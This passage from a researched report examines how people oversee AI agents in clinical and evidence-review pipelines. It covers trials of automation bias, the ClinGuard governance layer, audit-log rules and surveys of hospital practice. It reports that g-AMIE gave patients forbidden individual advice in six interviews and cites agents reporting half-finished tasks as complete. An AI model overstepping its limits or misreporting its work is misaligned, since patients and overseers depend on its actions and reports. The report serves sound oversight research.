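The workflow did not send the 1,670 unanimous exclusions to a human. The published review provides a partial check. It included 21 of the 1,784 trials, and the agents unanimously excluded none of those 21. By the rule of three, however, no misses among 21 trials is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 14%.

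The same paper describes a second system, which extracts results from trial reports and labels each value by confidence. It marked 63 of 804 values as low or medium confidence, and 43 of those were wrong. The 741 high-confidence values contained another 71 errors. A person who checked only the low- and medium-confidence values would therefore have seen 43 of the 114 errors.

The developers also flag high-confidence values from risky sources, such as blurred figures or reports with conflicting versions. They calculate that checking these as well would leave 21 errors, assuming the reviewer corrects every flagged mistake.

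A guideline group that relies on disagreement between screeners to find errors should also read a random sample of the records that every screener excluded, since screeners that make the same mistake don't disagree. The group could also make one of the screeners a person. In Figalová and colleagues' comparison, a person and a model together missed far fewer records than two runs of the same model.

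### Scores that only set the reading order

An agent's scores can also determine what people read first without removing anything. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, used such scores to build ClinGeX, an agent that interprets genetic findings. They collected about 44,900 databases, tools, guidelines and other resources that the agent might use. A language model scored most types of resource from 0 to 100 and sorted them into tiers. Eight clinical experts made the final choice and could keep a low-tier resource if it met an important need.

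The 195 guidelines received written comments but no score. Zheng and colleagues worried that reviewers would rely on a single number and wanted the experts to examine the reasons.

In principle, this design lets a human see every error in the scores, but people run out of time. If the eight experts divided the 44,900 entries equally and spent one minute on each, the reading would take each expert about 94 hours. Zheng and colleagues say that the tiers were not strict thresholds, but they also labelled the lowest scores "exclusion". If the experts stopped reading partway through the list, the score acted as a filter, and they would have missed any useful resource further down.

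A guideline group that ranks abstracts this way should record where the reader stopped. Otherwise, someone could later assume that a person had considered all 10,000.

### Before an action that is hard to undo

The governance layer in *ClinGuard* checks actions that an agent proposes in a hospital, such as sending a referral, before they take effect. Fixed rules check the agent's permissions, the source of each claim, the hospital's policies, any missing requirements and who is responsible. The layer then approves the action, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person. High-risk orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

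The system can give agents more freedom for some tasks than for others. At level 0, the agent only drafts actions, and at level 1, a human approves each one. At level 2, the agent can carry out certain low-risk administrative tasks by itself. If near misses or delays increase, the system automatically lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people.

ClinGuard's developers tested its checks by inserting faults into proposed actions, such as an invented policy number or a half-finished task reported as complete. The software intercepted 91% of 1,000 faults in proposals for synthetic patients and 87% of 500 in proposals based on hospital records. The developers derived the types of fault from the same rules that the software enforces, so these rates don't apply to errors that arise naturally. None of the proposals in the test was approved, partly because the records lacked required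 forms, so the test doesn't show how often the system would let a harmful action through.

An action can follow every rule and still be wrong. For example, an order for a drug could be complete, permitted and properly sourced even if the guideline pipeline had lost a trial showing that the drug was dangerous. A check on proposed actions also can't catch an action that an agent fails to propose, such as a follow-up scan it should have ordered. Dropping an abstract doesn't trigger a check either, because the group can reverse that decision as long as the file exists.

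All of these designs assume that people will recognise an error when they see it, but experiments with clinicians suggest they often don't.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested it in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

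Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received flawed advice in only three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

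That figure doesn't measure how often doctors caught errors, because some may not have seen the flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from flawed advice. It can't show whether they would have done better without AI, because all of them had access to it.

### Errors that remain after sign-off

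A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Twenty primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that, for each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately address the error, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use.

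Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 messages, 100 of them contain an error, and doctors catch one third of the flawed drafts. The number that remain after sign-off is

1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 67

All 1,000 messages would have a doctor's approval. A second doctor with the same catch rate would reduce the 67 errors to about 44, but only if the two doctors tended to miss different mistakes. If a better drafting system produced only 20 drafts with an error, about 13 would get through, so improving the drafts could reduce harm more than adding a second review.

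Twenty doctors and four flawed drafts are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Errors were also common in the simulation, appearing in more than one in five drafts. Newer models may make fewer errors, but doctors who rarely see errors may become less alert to them.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a pipeline's errors because some are not visible in the output. If 50 of the 100 flawed outputs were wrong only because a filter had discarded something, reviewers who couldn't see the discarded material might catch none of those 50 and a third of the other 50, leaving about 83 errors.

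### Doctors who oversee a diagnostic system

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested having a doctor review an AI's work before it reaches the patient. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's AMIE that interviews a patient by text but must not give individual medical advice. It then writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

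Patient actors played 60 scenarios, and 20 experienced primary care doctors reviewed the interviews. They also reviewed interviews conducted by less experienced doctors and by a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who had conducted each one. Other doctors then rated both the original and edited notes.

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Their edits improved the proposed diagnoses in four scenarios, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. Human review added more when the first draft was weaker. When less experienced doctors had written the notes, the edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios.

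The reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which may explain some of the lower ratings. Automation bias can't be the whole problem, because the reviewers didn't accept everything, and a reviewer can also replace a good answer with a worse one.

Some problems arose before a doctor reviewed the output. In six of the 60 interviews, g-AMIE gave the patient individual advice that no doctor had reviewed. The system also covered only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, though this was more than either group of clinicians covered. The transcript can't show how a patient would have answered a question that nobody asked, so the reviewing doctor has to notice the gap and arrange a follow-up.

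Reviewing took about 60% of the time that doctors had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues caution that their setup doesn't match existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Their study also used actors, and because it did not insert known errors, it did not measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

### Specialists who use a genomics agent

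Zheng and colleagues found much larger benefits when specialists used ClinGeX for difficult work. They gave 135 cases to 45 genomics professionals. Each professional handled nine cases, three without AI, three with the general chatbot DeepSeek and three with ClinGeX. Three different people assessed each case, one under each condition, and expert panels judged the final answers.

| Task | Correct without AI | Correct with DeepSeek | Correct with ClinGeX | Median time without AI and with ClinGeX |
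|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a genetic variant | 22% | 16% | 51% | 60 and 15 minutes |
| Interpreting findings in rare disease | 29% | 31% | 58% | 30 and 15 minutes |
| Choosing the next step in cancer care | 31% | 20% | 64% | 15 and 11 minutes |

The participants estimated their own times, and the difference for cancer care could be due to chance. The benefit depended on the tool, since accuracy with DeepSeek was about the same or lower.

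Even with ClinGeX, 57 of the 135 final answers were wrong. The table doesn't show how often specialists corrected ClinGeX's mistakes, or how often ClinGeX led them to a wrong answer.

A month of trial use also leaves unclear how well reviewers catch errors. Eleven senior professionals submitted feedback on 96 analyses. They fully adopted ClinGeX's conclusion in 70, partly adopted it in 21 and did not adopt it in five. The conclusions may have been very good, or the professionals may have trusted them too readily. The professionals also chose which analyses to submit, and the researchers did not allow the results to influence patient care.

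### Time and workload

Careful checking can use up the time that AI saves. AI drafts cut clinicians' response time by about 20 seconds per message, or 7%, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. An extra 20 seconds of checking per message would cancel that gain. Errors and unnecessary details also add to the editing that drafts need, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

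Systems can also produce drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages received no reply. Holding back drafts that clinicians are unlikely to need would give them more time to check the others.

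Too many warnings create a similar problem, because people start to dismiss them. ClinGuard tracks how often staff override its verdicts. If they override them too often for one type of task, the developers adjust the threshold and test it in the background, and clinicians review the change before it takes effect. Raising a threshold reduces the workload but may let more errors through, so a hospital should measure both.

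### Experience, evidence and the order of judgement

More experienced reviewers resist wrong advice better, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital that assigns routine sign-off to its most junior staff may therefore catch far fewer AI errors.

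Reviewers also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Showing them the evidence beside the answer should help, but the kind of evidence matters. The same review reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. For an excluded abstract, quoting the relevant sentence and linking to the full text would probably help more than a fluent paragraph defending the exclusion. Reviewers may also need help with a long record, for example from an auditor agent like the one in DiscoveryAgent's small human study.

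A reviewer should also see any disagreement among the agents, especially because panels of agents can reach a false consensus. A clinician who reads only "no enlargement of the ventricles" has no particular reason to look at the scan again. Learning that one of three agents disagreed would give them a reason. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments compared reviewers who saw a dissenting view with reviewers who did not.

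Clinicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The effect was particularly strong when an explanation from a language model came first. A review screen could therefore show the patient's information and ask the clinician for a provisional diagnosis before revealing the AI's.

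Reviewers who judge each case before seeing the model's output have to do the task as well as check it, which removes much of the time saved. This could be worthwhile for serious diagnoses, but a librarian who judged 10,000 abstracts first would be repeating the whole screening. A guideline group could use the method on a sample, as in the audit of 207 rejected records, where neither reader saw the model's decisions.

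Clinicians may also need a clear routine for working with AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied collaborative workflows for diagnosis with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work suggesting that AI support helps more when it comes with training or is part of such a workflow. But the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had also received training, so a routine that helps clinicians use good advice may not protect them from bad advice.

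### The case for mandatory sign-off

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, argue that clinicians should approve an agent's high-impact decisions, which would keep responsibility with clinicians. Unlike older systems, which offered a single prediction for a doctor to consider, an agent can carry out a sequence of actions. They would let agents gather information and prepare options, but require approval before a diagnosis or treatment recommendation reaches a patient and before any change of dose.

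Even an imperfect reviewer can prevent harm. A reviewer who catches one third of errors would stop about 33 of the 100 flawed messages in the earlier example. The clinician may also know something missing from the record, such as that the patient can't swallow tablets. If a decision can't be reversed, the chance of catching an error justifies a few minutes' delay.

### The case that sign-off shifts blame

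Critics doubt that routine review makes care safer. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics cites a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The article suggests this is partly because experts often distrust and override algorithms, even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. The edits that made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse are consistent with this explanation. The article also suggests that experts may lose skill at tasks they hand over to AI, and so become less able to check it.

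This evidence is a weaker argument against requiring human sign-off for high-risk actions. Average accuracy gives a trivial error the same weight as a fatal one, so a reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still prevent a few disasters. The comparison with AI alone also applies to a particular hospital only if the AI works as well there as it did in the studies.

The objection about blame is harder to answer. In the example of 1,000 messages, a doctor approved each of the 67 errors that got through. If a patient is harmed, the hospital and the developer can point to that approval, although the doctor may have had only seconds to read the draft. In a pipeline, the doctor may also have had no access to the material that would have revealed the error. Sign-off then makes it easy to hold the doctor responsible without changing the system that produced the error.

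Laws may require human oversight, but a signature alone is weak evidence that the oversight works. Sign-off is most justified for serious decisions that are hard to reverse, provided the reviewer has enough time, the relevant evidence and the authority to refuse. For thousands of routine items, a hospital would probably prevent more harm by improving the filter and having people read samples of what it rejects than by requiring sign-off on every item.

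A hospital can also measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch. It could add known errors to a small share of the drafts awaiting review, use software to stop those errors from reaching patients, and count how many the reviewers find. ClinGuard raises an alarm if its checks approve every action over a period when the rules have not changed. The same alarm could apply to human reviewers, since someone who has approved 1,000 drafts in a row may have stopped reading them, although the drafts may also have been excellent.

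## What laws, standards and surveys say about records and review

Most current rules require records of what a system did or changed, but none of the main ones clearly requires a record of everything an agent discarded. A hospital could still choose to keep every rejected item and have someone read a sample.

### Research, decision support and medical devices

The rules for a pipeline depend mainly on its purpose. The EU AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it doesn't apply to the pipeline that searches notes for skin reactions if researchers build it only to study how common the reactions are. Privacy law still applies. If a hospital uses the same agents to alert doctors to patients who need treatment, the pipeline is probably a medical device.

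The Act's requirements for logs and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product that an outside body must assess, as many medical devices are, or if its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes the triage of emergency patients but not the screening of medical literature. The guideline pipeline would probably meet neither condition because its summary isn't about any individual patient, although one bad recommendation could affect thousands of patients.

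Developers can't avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into small parts. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, they must assess a multi-agent system from end to end, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. An agent that only sorts notes would therefore count as part of the system that recommends a treatment. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the class either, because human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm. The guidelines aren't law, but Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, expects regulators to use them as a starting point. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

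The table compares the main European, US and international rules. The FDA is the US regulator of medicines and medical devices.

| Rule | Does it cover a pipeline of agents? | Does it require a record of rejected items? | Who reviews what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes, as one system | Not explicitly, only of relevant events | People chosen by the hospital oversee the system |
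| 21 CFR Part 11, the US rule on electronic records | If it handles records that FDA rules require | No, only of records that someone creates, changes or deletes | FDA inspectors can examine the audit trail |
| HIPAA Security Rule, for US health data | If it uses identifiable electronic health data | No, only of activity in the system | The hospital regularly reviews its activity logs |
| US exemption for decision support software | If it only advises health professionals | No | The professional can review the basis of each recommendation |
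| ICH E6(R3), the international guideline for clinical trials | If it handles trial data | Not explicitly, mainly of data changes and workflow actions | Trial staff review data and audit trails according to risk |
| Annex 11, the EU guideline on computer systems in medicines manufacturing | If the manufacturer uses it in regulated work | No, only of changes and deletions | The manufacturer regularly reviews audit trails |

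### Logs under the EU AI Act

The logging rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events that help people identify risks, follow the product after its sale and monitor its daily operation. The article doesn't mention items that a system considered and dropped.

A regulator could still argue that it covers them, because if a system that looks for cognitive decline misses a third of affected patients, nobody can identify that risk from a log of the patients it flagged. A developer could reply that the time, model version and output of each run are enough. Both readings fit the text, and the technical standards that could settle the question are late.

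Article 12 lists detailed log requirements for only one use, identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces. The log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which inputs led to a match and who verified the results. The list doesn't include inputs that led to no match. Leaving them out protects privacy, since a full log would include the face of everyone who walked past the camera. But if the guideline pipeline followed the same pattern, its log would cover the 300 abstracts it kept and omit the other 9,700.

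Hospitals that use a high-risk AI system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the matching rule for providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own names. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different one.

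Six months is far too short for some errors, such as an agent overlooking early signs of dementia, which may not be diagnosed until years later. The Act also requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market. Five years after a missed diagnosis, an investigator might therefore learn how the developer designed the system, but not what it did with the patient's notes.

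Both retention rules apply only to logs under the organisation's control. A hospital that buys a finished product may receive a list of flagged patients while the vendor holds the messages between agents. The hospital would then need a contract that gives it access to those messages and requires the vendor to keep them long enough for the hospital's investigations.

None of these logging duties is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a proposal to move medical devices out of the high-risk rules failed, so the rules still cover them. However, the Commission can limit requirements that duplicate those in equally protective product laws.

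Systems already in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could put a diagnostic pipeline into service in July 2028 and never have to add the logs if it made no such change. It is unclear how this applies to agents, whose developers often replace the underlying model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which may affect some public hospitals.

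The 2026 regulation also lists "Agentic AI" among the types of technology for which outside assessors can seek approval, but this doesn't add any logging duties. Under another provision, the EU's AI Office can order the operators it supervises to retain all data needed to check compliance, which could include rejected items if the operator still has them.

### What human oversight means in the Act

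Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

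These articles don't require a person to approve every output of a medical system. A hospital could instead have trained staff monitor the system's performance and read samples of its output.

The Act's requirement for authority and support should rule out the weakest forms of sign-off. A doctor who has 20 seconds per message and can't open the source notes has little support. But the Act sets no minimum review time and doesn't mention access to rejected items, so a hospital and a regulator could disagree about whether this arrangement is legal.

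### Audit trails under US law

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997, sets conditions for electronic records that FDA rules require companies to keep or submit, such as the data behind a new drug application. A system must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". New entries must not hide old ones, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the records.

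Suppose a drug company uses an agent to prepare a safety review. The agent reads 5,000 reports of side effects and copies 200 into a table. The audit trail must record that the agent created the table. The other 4,800 reports remain unchanged in their original database, so the trail could meet the rule without showing that the agent rejected them, or why.

The word "operator" also causes difficulty because the rule predates software that chooses its own next step. If a pipeline of six agents works under one employee's account, the trail may record every action as that employee's. The company would need to give each agent a separate identity to tell which one made a mistake. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but companies still had to follow the other rules that require the records.

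Part 11 has stricter requirements for signatures. A signed electronic record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An inspector can learn from the signature who approved a safety review and when, but not whether that person saw the 4,800 rejected reports.

HIPAA's broader logging rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs. The rule covers an agent that opens patient charts in these systems, whatever it does with them. But the rule's main purpose is to protect data, so a log can comply without recording what the agent concluded about any patient. Reviewers also usually look for improper access rather than missed diagnoses.

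HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain security documentation for six years. This includes written policies, but the rule doesn't clearly cover every entry in an activity log. A hospital that wants to investigate old decisions should set its own retention period for the pipeline's records.

### When a clinician can review the basis

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information and must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must also support a health professional's decisions and let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

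The basis for a pipeline's recommendation is hard to define. Suppose an agent recommends a drug and cites three trials. A doctor can open all three and confirm they support the drug. But if a filter dropped a fourth trial that found serious harm, the doctor has reviewed the stated basis and may still make the wrong decision.

The basis could be read narrowly as the three cited trials, or more widely to include how the pipeline chose them. Under the wider reading, the doctor would also need the search, the criteria and the list of exclusions. The law doesn't settle which reading applies. The wider one gives better protection, but no doctor could examine thousands of exclusions during an appointment. A practical compromise would be to show the filter's measured miss rate and let the doctor search the exclusions for a particular trial.

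The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption recommended that software flag missing or corrupted data to the professional. This would help if a blood test never reached the system, but it is less clear that it would apply if the test arrived and a summarising agent left it out.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In a panel of agents, the agent that merges their outputs may reduce several options to one. A doctor would need to see the rejected options to judge whether only one was appropriate.

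The exemption is also meant for software whose recommendations a professional will consider. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) points out that the FDA guidance and HTI-5, a proposed federal rule on health software, were mostly written for systems that advise. An agent that carries out a treatment decision by itself gives no one a chance to review the basis for the decision beforehand, so this exemption would not fit. Purely administrative software, such as a program that books appointments, has a separate exemption.

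### Clinical trials and medicines manufacturing

Rules for clinical trials come closer to requiring a record of rejected people. The international guideline ICH E6(R3), adopted in January 2025, asks for systems that preserve the first entry of each piece of data and document later changes and deletions, with reasons where appropriate. The systems should also record workflow actions. The guideline says staff should plan reviews of data and audit trails and adapt them to the trial's risks. These principles apply to trial data whether a person or an agent enters it.

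Trial sites also commonly keep a log of the people they screen, and the guideline's previous version listed this log among a trial's essential documents. The log shows who entered screening but never joined the trial.

However, an agent may filter patients before the screening log begins. If it searches the records of 50,000 patients and proposes 400 to the trial staff, the log starts with those 400. If the agent tended to miss patients whose doctors write short notes, the researchers could discover this only from a record of the other 49,600.

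For medicines manufacturing, the current EU text is Annex 11 of the guide to good manufacturing practice. Manufacturers should consider, based on risk, keeping an audit trail of important changes and deletions, and they should document the reasons and review the trail regularly. TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11 Requirements for Computerised Systems in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* says they must also protect stored data from damage and check that it remains readable and accurate. TechnoLynx, a vendor, adds that records from AI systems should include the model version, a reference to the input and the confidence score. This interpretation is sensible, but Annex 11 dates from 2011 and doesn't mention AI models.

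The 2025 draft of Annex 22, which deals with AI directly, would have systems log a confidence score for each classification where applicable. It also recommends considering an "undecided" label for uncertain cases. If a model inspected 10,000 vials and rejected 50, the log would contain all 10,000 scores. This would be much closer to a full record of filtering decisions than anything in the other rules.

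The draft bars language models from critical manufacturing uses, so its logging requirement would not apply to agents built on them there. The European Medicines Agency is reconsidering the ban after companies and other respondents supported allowing these models, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. If the agency lifts the ban but keeps the logging requirement, manufacturers could have to record far more about what their agents reject than hospitals do.

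IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that Annex 22 was still a draft in August 2026. The consultation on it has closed, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which also covers revisions to Annex 11 and the chapter on documentation. Pütz reports that in November PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, supported setting up an expert group on AI. The software company Scilife notes that manufacturers must apply the existing Annex 11 until Annex 22 takes effect.

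### Guidance from professional bodies

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, took two positions on AI in 2026 that are not easy to reconcile. At its annual meeting in June, it adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and call for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. In October it published a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that such agents must have supporting evidence and maintain high-quality performance. The framework's four questions concern which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable.

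The two positions are compatible if physicians supervise the agent without approving each step. In that case, the evidence for giving an agent more freedom should include the cases it misses. A hospital could find that doctors accept 95% of an agent's referrals without learning how many patients needed a referral and never got one.

The AMA also published a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which one party agrees to cover another's legal costs. Dividing responsibility fairly will often depend on the pipeline's record. If a patient's allergy was missing from a summary, the parties need to know whether the hospital's data lacked it, the vendor's agent dropped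 it or the doctor overlooked it.

Roberts and Kowalczyk argue for governing every step an agent takes, in a joint series by the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, and a physician committee at the health technology organisation HIMSS. They describe an agent that handles referrals for colonoscopies. It identifies an eligible patient, checks the required information, contacts the patient, offers appointments, books one and sends preparation instructions. A correct final booking doesn't show that the agent had permission for each step.

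Roberts and Kowalczyk would have hospitals specify which tools an agent can use, which systems it can change and when it must ask a person for help. They also want staff to be able to reconstruct what happened. An agent acts too quickly for a manager to watch it work as they would an employee, so Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that supervision has to rely on a record of what it does. Almost every certified health record system already logs who opened or changed a record, and they want to extend these single entries into a sequence that covers the agent's whole task.

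Their argument is strong for actions, but the path in their example starts with a patient the agent judged eligible. To find patients the agent wrongly passed over, the hospital would also need an entry for every patient it considered.

*AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) proposes a short test for human review. The test checks whether reviewers can see the source information, see the system's uncertainty and correct a suggestion before it enters the workflow. A hospital could easily apply this test to a review screen, but it has a similar problem because it covers only suggestions that reach the reviewer. It should also check whether the reviewer can find the items that the system left out.

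In 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support systematic reviews, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, issued a joint position on AI in evidence synthesis. Under it, researchers remain responsible for their reviews when they use AI. They must make sure that AI doesn't undermine the review's methods, and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements. The guideline group would therefore be responsible for all 9,700 exclusions and would have to disclose its use of the screening agent. For readers to find out what happened to abstract 4,817, the group would also have to publish the individual decisions, as the software review of test oracles did.

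### What organisations do in practice

Evidence about what hospitals do is much weaker than evidence about what the rules require. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing.

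Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live, but the result doesn't support such a strong claim. A hospital may hold a monthly safety meeting that its researchers never mention in a paper about accuracy. Many papers also describe a system's development or first months, before there is much long-term oversight to report. To find out whether these hospitals had stopped supervising their systems, someone would have to ask them or inspect their records.

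Twelve studies are also a very small sample. Even if it were random, finding no mechanism in any of them would be consistent with up to 22% of all such papers describing one. Yesil's article doesn't name the review or explain how its researchers chose the studies, so readers can't judge how representative they are. The missing descriptions do make it hard for other hospitals to learn from the arrangements in these 12 studies.

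*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzes answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used their own data to evaluate a model's accuracy, and 44% had used it to check for bias.

These figures suggest that many hospitals relied on models without testing them locally, but they date from before hospitals began to adopt agents. The hospitals also reported their own practices, and one that had tested a single model once could give the same answer as one that tested all its models every month. The figures don't show whether anyone kept the cases a model had not flagged.

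*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers agents more directly, though mostly outside medicine. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in detail. Among the production agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate them. The practitioners were not a random sample, and agents have become much more capable since then. Frequent human intervention doesn't mean that people saw what an agent had discarded, because an agent like the screening agent could reject thousands of abstracts in a single step.

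Scilife cites a Define Ventures report in which 85% of respondents from the 20 largest drug companies considered AI an immediate priority. The research included executives from 16 of these companies and did not measure the quality of their records. In April 2026, the FDA devoted a subsection of a warning letter to a manufacturer's inappropriate use of AI.

Hospitals already have products that act with less direct supervision. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centres, describes software from the health records company Epic that can search clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance. Other agents submit requests for insurance approval without a person starting the process, and some inbox tools can send replies to patients. The guide warns that failures in such systems can spread before anyone notices and are hard to trace.

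A more useful survey would ask hospitals to produce a record instead of asking whether they have an oversight policy. Researchers could choose a patient whom an agent had considered and rejected three months earlier, then ask for the notes it read, its verdict and reason, and the name of anyone who reviewed the decision. To choose the patient, they would need a list of everyone the agent had considered, and a hospital's inability to supply that list would itself be an important finding.
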